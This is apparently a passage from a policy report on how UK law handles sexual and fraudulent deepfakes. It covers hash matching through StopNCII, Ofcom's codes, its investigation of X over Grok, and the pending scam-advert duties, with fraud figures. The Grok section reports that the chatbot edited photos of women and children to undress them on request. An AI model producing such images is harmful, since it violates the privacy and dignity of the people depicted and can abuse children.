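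### Hash matching, from a phone to a platform

Hash matching can stop a known image at upload, whereas a 48-hour removal rule starts only after somebody has found the image. Suppose a man turns a colleague's holiday photograph into a fake nude and sends it to her with a threat to post it. She selects the picture on her phone using StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL. As SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* explains, the software calculates the picture's fingerprint, or hash, on her own device. Only the hash leaves her phone and goes into the database.

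StopNCII needs a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, unlike the hash in a C2PA manifest. Typically the software shrinks the picture to a small grid and records the pattern of light and dark as a string of bits. Say the string has 256 bits and a platform counts two hashes as a match if they differ by no more than 30. If the man compresses the picture and trims an edge before posting it, perhaps 12 bits change and the platform still detects it, but pasting it into a collage might change 90 bits, and the platform would miss it.

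A match doesn't prove that the image is illegal. Since the picture never left the woman's phone, nobody at StopNCII could have looked at it, and a mistaken or malicious user could submit the hash of a lawful photograph. Under Ofcom's code, the platform responds to a match by judging whether the picture shows, or appears to show, a person in an intimate state and whether that person consented to the sharing. If it concludes that the image is illegal, it removes it. On the day it announced the measure, Ofcom also released draft guidance on how many matches people should review (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review*, 2026).

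Some matches will be wrong. A hash holds far less information than a picture, so two unrelated pictures occasionally produce the same hash, which engineers call a collision. Ofcom's 2024 paper identified a particular risk of false matches with deepfakes, because they often start as real photographs. If the man altered only the woman's clothes, her original holiday picture might be close enough to the fake for a platform to block both. A stricter threshold would prevent some of these mistakes but let more edited copies through. Ofcom's paper also uses "collision" for small edits that change a hash without visibly changing the picture, which cause platforms to miss matches.

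The biggest limitation of hash matching is that it finds only images that somebody has already submitted. If someone runs the same photograph through a deepfake app again, the new image may have a different pose or background and therefore a different hash. A woman also can't submit a fake that she doesn't know about or doesn't have a copy of.

### From the June 2025 proposal to the September 2026 deadline

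In its 2024 paper, Ofcom noted that a hash database for intimate images already existed, but promised only to study the technique further. It proposed hash matching for these images in a consultation in June 2025, after Whitehead had left, according to the government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*. Ofcom had planned to announce its decision with other new measures in autumn 2026, but early that year it brought the decision forward to May, citing the urgent need to protect women and girls. It said the measure could take effect as soon as the summer.

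Ofcom announced the decision on 18 May in its *Statement* (2026), three days after Oliver Griffiths, Whitehead's successor, signed the code changes. The *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) cover certain services where people can share images or videos, and the *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) cover large general search services. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommended using StopNCII or a similar database. On 1 June, the government said there was a clear legal expectation that services would use perceptual hash matching or demonstrably equivalent tools (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

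The measure took effect on 30 September 2026, fifteen months after Ofcom proposed it. Three weeks before it took effect, Ofcom opened a programme to check whether services were ready, focusing on pornography and instant messaging. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. On 26 October Ofcom also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it declined to name because of the nature of the sites. It planned to approach more small, high-risk services.

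Blocking UK visitors does more to satisfy the regulator than to help the victim. The Act protects people in the UK from seeing illegal content, but doesn't require sites to hide it from people elsewhere. If an ex-partner posts a fake nude of a woman in Leeds, her relatives in Dublin can still see it after the block, and so can anyone in Leeds who disguises their location.

UK law treats a sexual deepfake of someone under 18 as child sexual abuse material, and even possessing it is a crime. On 16 November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced strengthened rules requiring sites and apps to introduce more robust measures against such material.

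### Grok and X

The most prominent test of these duties began before the hash matching measure existed. In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress people on request. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes large numbers of these images of women and children. Hash matching would have done little against them because each image was new.

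Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It set out to check whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, taken appropriate steps to stop users from seeing intimate image abuse and child abuse material, and removed illegal images quickly. It also asked whether X kept children away from pornography.

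On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, or generate pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis where that is illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, because it also covered what X had done before the images spread. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom explained that British law sets a high bar for asking a court to block a service, and that Ofcom would not routinely ask for this because of the effect on free expression.

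Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), it had found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography without proving their age. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them, to concentrate on illegal content. This was sensible because it keeps the case on the question that started it and leaves Ofcom less to prove. But nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued even a provisional finding. The investigation is still listed as open, and Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year.

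### The same image in a standalone chatbot

Ofcom can investigate X because Grok's pictures appear there in public replies, where other users can see them. But if someone makes the same picture privately in the standalone Grok app, run by X's sister company xAI, the duties on illegal content may not apply. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, and could only consider whether xAI had the age checks that the Act requires of services that publish pornography.

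Ofcom's investigation of X does not cover the creation of sexual deepfakes. Simmons & Simmons point out that in early January creating one was neither an offence in force nor a priority offence, so Ofcom could examine only how X handled the risk of them spreading. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has more scope to examine their creation. On 3 February it opened an investigation of X and xAI, and it is looking at whether they used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

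The criminal law has since changed more than the regulation of chatbots. A person who makes a fake nude of an adult in a private app now commits an offence, and the app's supplier may commit one too if the tool meets the test in section 99. Ofcom's powers over standalone chatbots will not change until ministers use section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to AI services. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then.

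### The burden on victims

Two survivors, Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious, told ITV News that the May decision was a step forward but did not go nearly far enough, according to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. Watts said that women in their position were searching the internet for pictures of themselves, and that responsibility should lie with the sites and their moderators. Stanhope did not trust sites to remove material that people were looking for.

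Jess Smith, Ofcom's principal for online safety, replied that a victim would now need to report an image only once, because every site covered by the measure could receive the hash. That helps a woman who knows about the image and has a copy, but it doesn't answer Watts's objection, which was about women who don't know about the images. The objection applies at least as strongly to deepfakes, because the victim of a fake took no part in anything that might make her suspect it exists.

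Ofcom conceded to ITV News that compliance by technology companies was "not where we would want it to be". Google and Microsoft said they already used hash matching, so the long wait for the measure probably mattered most on sites that did not want to adopt it, including those Stanhope had in mind.

Demand for help is still growing. SWGfL reports that its Revenge Porn Helpline asked platforms to remove 20,841 images in 2025, up from 15,518 the year before, and that 94% of the content came down. If that rate applies to all 20,841, about 1,250 images stayed up. The figures cover real images as well as fakes. SWGfL also has an interest in the matter, since it runs the database that Ofcom recommends and became Ofcom's partner in September 2026.

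In November 2025 Ofcom published the guidance on protecting women and girls that Whitehead had mentioned in July 2024. Besides intimate images, the guidance covers misogynistic abuse, coordinated harassment, location-sharing features and better reporting tools. In September 2026 Ofcom asked victims' groups and researchers to say by 6 November how women's experiences online had changed since its publication. In summer 2027 Ofcom will publish a report on the industry's progress, and it says it will consider recommending changes to the Act if services have done too little.

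## Deepfake fraud and scam advertising

Unlike a sexual deepfake, a fraudulent one works only if it convinces someone, usually that a person they trust is recommending or requesting a payment. Three examples in Ofcom's 2024 paper show how fraudsters do this.

A fake Facebook advert for an Elon Musk investment used the face of Martin Lewis, whom many people in Britain associate with careful advice about money. A celebrity's refusal to do adverts offers limited protection against such fakes. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) describes a test in which people saw a fake advert featuring a public figure who had repeatedly said they don't do adverts. Of those tested, 23% thought it was genuine and 18% weren't sure.

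Romance scammers may build profiles from AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist. A video call used to be a sensible way to check an online stranger's identity, but some fraudsters now use software that swaps their face for another during the call. In the most expensive example of deepfake fraud, a finance worker at a multinational firm transferred about £20m to fraudsters after a video call.

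### Posts, paid adverts and calls

The Online Safety Act treats these frauds differently, because its duties depend on how a deepfake reaches the victim.

Fraud is a priority offence, so section 10 of the Act requires user-to-user services to try to keep fraudulent content away from users as well as remove it. Section 59 limits this duty to "regulated user-generated content", which is broadly material that one user posts or sends and another can encounter.

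Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) sets out separate rules for paid adverts. Under section 236, an advert is paid-for if the service receives money or another benefit for it and the parties to the advertising contract have agreed the system that places it. Section 38 requires the largest user-to-user services, known as Category 1, to have proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts and to take them down quickly. Section 39 puts a similar duty on the largest search services, known as Category 2A. Section 40 lists the offences that make an advert fraudulent, including fraud by false representation and illegal promotion of investments.

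Section 55 exempts emails, text messages and live voice calls between two users. An ordinary telephone call falls outside the Act anyway, because it doesn't take place on an online service.

| How the deepfake reaches the victim | Sections | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A post, profile, message or video call on a user-to-user service | 10 and 59 | Duty in force since March 2025 |
| A paid advert on a Category 1 service | 38 and 40 | Duty not yet in force |
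| A paid advert on a Category 2A search service | 39 and 40 | Duty not yet in force |
| A paid advert anywhere else, unless it also counts as a user's post | None | No duty |
| An email, a text or a live one-to-one voice call | 55 | Exempt |

Facebook would now have to deal with the Martin Lewis video under section 10 if a user posted it, but if a fraudster paid to run it as an advert, only section 38 would apply, and that imposes no duty yet. Viewers can't reliably tell the difference. Ofcom showed people six examples and asked which were paid-for adverts. Only 3% got all six right, and 52% got three or fewer right. Some users also pay to spread an ordinary post more widely, and the platform has to decide in the first instance which set of rules applies.

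The Act covers a romance scammer's profile, messages and video calls on a dating app. It wouldn't cover a live one-to-one voice call on the same app, even if the scammer used a cloned voice, because section 55 exempts calls that consist solely of sound. This is odd, since a cloned voice can deceive a victim just as well. The protection for video calls is also weak in practice. Ofcom's Mark Bunting told peers that the regulator cannot require companies to use scanning tools in private communications (Communications and Digital Committee, *Ofcom leadership*, 2025). The Act makes a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material but not for fraud. A dating app can still act on a suspicious profile or a victim's report.

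The Act did not protect the finance worker in Hong Kong because its duties concern services as they affect UK users. If the same fraud happened in Manchester, the Act might cover the video call, depending on the service, but not an email inviting the worker to join it. Either way, the platform would probably have no reason to intervene before the money had gone. A rule that staff must confirm large payments by calling a known number would offer more protection.

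Many scams also move from one channel to another. Among people who had interacted with a potentially fraudulent advert, 24% told Ofcom's researchers that a scammer contacted them afterwards, most often by email. Even once section 38 is in force, the Act will often cover the advert but not the later conversation in which the victim loses money.

### What the December 2024 Codes kept

Ofcom's November 2023 draft Codes contained two measures aimed largely at fraud in users' posts: a reporting channel for trusted organisations and clearer rules for verified accounts. Under those rules, platforms would have clear internal policies on the badges they give to well-known accounts or sell to subscribers, and would explain to users what a badge means.

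The final Codes of December 2024 kept both measures for large services with a medium or high risk of fraud. Neither does much to stop a convincing deepfake. A badge helps people recognise a celebrity's real account, but it doesn't stop a stranger from using the celebrity's face, and a badge that anyone can buy is little proof of identity. The reporting channel should get fraudulent posts removed faster, but only after an expert has found them, and some people may have paid by then.

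### The Fraudulent Advertising Code

Ofcom was planning a code on fraudulent advertising in July 2024, while Whitehead was still in charge of online safety, and the code remains a draft.

The advertising duties are delayed mainly because they depend on a register of the largest services. In a written answer from March 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said the duties would not start until Ofcom had published the register and Parliament had approved the final Code. At that time, Ofcom expected to consult by early 2026. Ministers set the thresholds for the register in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the thresholds in court and lost that August. By December, Ofcom had moved the consultation to mid-2026, as the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 11th December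 2025* (2025).

Ofcom published the register and the draft Code together on 10 July 2026. Every service covered by the advertising duties has at least seven million monthly UK users. Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety* names Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat as Category 1 services. The Code would not normally cover a scam advert on a newspaper's website.

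Ofcom (2026) proposed nearly 40 measures. Most of them concern the advertiser more than the advert:

- **Identity checks:** Platforms would check that people opening advertising accounts work for the business they claim to represent, and look for signs that an account is likely to commit fraud.
- **Permission to sell:** They would check that anyone advertising financial products is legally allowed to do so.
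- **Account security and bans:** They would protect genuine advertisers' accounts from hijackers, ban fraudulent advertisers and stop them from returning.
- **AI tools:** Platforms that offer advertisers AI tools for making adverts would test those tools for weaknesses and fix what they find.
- **Reporting:** Expert organisations would get a dedicated reporting channel and a searchable library of adverts.

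This approach suits deepfakes well because the account checks don't require a platform to work out whether a video is real. An unauthorised firm selling investments would fail the check on financial advertisers regardless of whose face it used. Advertisers also submit adverts before they go live, so a platform that runs its own advertising system can examine both the advert and the account first, an opportunity it lacks with ordinary posts. If an advert arrives through outside intermediaries, the platform may not know who the advertiser is.

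Banning advertisers could greatly reduce scam adverts if a few advertisers place most of them. Ofcom cites a study by the security company Gen Digital, which examined 14.5 million adverts on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days and traced 56% of the scam adverts to ten advertisers. Gen Digital sells protection against scams. Its study also counted adverts that linked to malware as scams, so the figure may not hold for fraud alone. Fraudsters can avoid the checks by hijacking or buying a legitimate advertiser's account.

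The draft did not specify how platforms should use automated detection. Ofcom planned to consult on that separately in autumn 2026, after settling its general approach to detection technology.

The consultation on the draft Code closed on 2 October. The Home Office and the Treasury backed the proposals on 1 December, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026), but their support did not change the law. Ofcom is considering the responses and expects to publish its final decisions by mid-2027 at the latest, almost three years after the discussion paper. Parliament must then approve the Code.

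### What the fraud figures count

The available figures either cover deepfakes alone or measure victims and losses, but none does both. Two of the figures in the table below come from Ofcom's 2024 paper. For one, the communications company Fenimore Harper counted deepfake adverts of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on Facebook. For the other, Onfido, which sells identity checks, counted attempts to get past its own systems. The £1.28bn figure is from IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026), and the other three appear in Ofcom's 2026 consultation.

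| Figure | What it counts | Deepfakes only? |
|---|---|---|
| 143 adverts shown to over 400,000 people, December 2023 to January 2024 | Adverts and their audience | Yes |
| 3,000% rise from 2022 to 2023 | Attempts to defeat one company's identity checks | Yes |
| 181,000 to 202,000 people a year | Estimated UK users who lose money through fraudulent adverts | No |
| £1.28bn in 2025 | UK losses to payment fraud | No |
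| 4.4 million incidents in 2025 | Estimated frauds in England and Wales | No |
| £9.2bn in the year to March 2024 | Estimated economic and social cost of fraud against individuals in England and Wales | No |

The Sunak figure shows that deepfake adverts reached a large audience on one platform, but not how many people believed them or paid. Onfido's 3,000% increase means that attempts rose to 31 times their earlier level, but it doesn't show how many there were. The company also said that a small number of fraudsters made most of the attempts, so they may account for most of the rise. They were trying to pass identity checks, which is a different crime from tricking the public with an advert.

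The £1.28bn covers payment fraud of every kind, but readers could easily mistake it for the cost of AI fraud because IBTimes UK reports it alongside banks' warnings about deepfakes and cloned voices. Ofcom's estimate of 181,000 to 202,000 victims is the most useful official figure for judging the advertising duties, though it also includes victims of adverts made without AI. Ofcom says it estimated cautiously to avoid overstating the number, and that the true figure may be much higher because many victims never report fraud. Even with better reporting, some deepfake fraud could go unidentified, because someone who loses money to a fake video may never learn that AI made it.

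Two years after promising to study deepfake fraud, Ofcom still relied partly on its original evidence in the consultation. The consultation's only official figure on deepfake adverts comes from the June 2024 poll. Of the people aged 16 and over who thought they had seen a deepfake, 45% said they had seen one in a scam advert, which is about 19% of everyone polled. Ofcom also repeated a technology firm's claim, which it had cited in its 2024 paper, that the cost of cloning a voice had fallen in a year from more than $10,000 to a few dollars.

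Some indirect evidence suggests that deepfakes contribute to serious losses. Investment scams, which fraudsters often promote with fake celebrity endorsements, made up 38% of losses from authorised push payment fraud in the first half of 2025. In this type of fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Ofcom also found that 35% of people who interacted with a suspected scam advert featuring an influencer or social media personality lost money, compared with 26% for suspected scam adverts overall. These adverts didn't necessarily use AI, but the difference suggests why fraudsters would want their adverts to feature well-known people.

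### The case for faster and wider duties

Banks argue that technology firms profit from fraud that starts on their platforms. Two-thirds of authorised push payment scams begin there, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance, whose annual report Computer Weekly covered in *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). Banks have their own interest in moving responsibility to platforms, because they have had to reimburse many victims of these scams since October 2024. But victims also lose out under the present arrangement, since many don't qualify for reimbursement, as Cavaglieri pointed out in *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms*, written for the consumer group Which? in September 2026.

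Ofcom's analysis supports much of the banks' argument. Platforms have weak financial reasons to turn fraudsters away, because they earn money from fraudulent adverts while victims bear most of the cost. Checks on advertisers also cost money and make advertising space harder to sell. Ofcom cites a Reuters report that Meta's internal projections attributed a significant percentage of its revenue to fraudulent adverts. Meta told Reuters that the estimate was rough and included too much.

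Which? and UK Finance asked ministers in March 2025 to fast-track the advertising duties. Which?'s *What is the government's new Fraud Strategy* says protection will probably not arrive until 2027 because of repeated delays by Ofcom. In October 2026, Lipson (2026), in *Scams in plain sight*, found that social media platforms and search engines were still carrying adverts from firms on the Financial Conduct Authority's public warning list. Platforms could stop many of these adverts by checking advertisers against the list, and could start without a Code. The advertising agencies' professional body, the IPA (2026), says agencies also want platforms to do more because scam adverts damage trust in genuine ones.

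Ofcom defends its timetable by saying that Parliament gave it 18 months to finish the codes on illegal content and child protection. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in May 2025 that it had met that deadline and that the duties on the largest services were still to come (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of Ofcom*, 2025). This explains why advertising came later, but only partly explains why Ofcom then missed its own date for the consultation. In July 2026 Ofcom said that firms "should not drag their heels" and could start improving at once. It accepted that the proposed measures could be expensive but judged them worth the cost, and noted that no major platform had all of them in place.

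In an April answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that platforms must already remove scam content and that Ofcom has robust powers to act. That is true of users' posts, but Which? and the banks are complaining about paid adverts. The government went further in its Fraud Strategy of March 2026, warning that online platforms and telecoms firms could face legislation if they do too little, as Figueiredo (2026) reported. Legislation could matter for calls and texts, which the advertising Code won't cover. The strategy also includes £250m of planned spending over three years. A separate taskforce with the advertising industry will report to ministers in early 2027.

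Google and X stressed in their evidence to Ofcom that fraudsters adapt quickly. This is a good reason not to write a fixed list of warning signs into the Code. Under the draft, each platform would instead assess which signs of fraud matter on its own service. It is a weaker reason for delay, because fraudsters will keep adapting whenever the duties begin.
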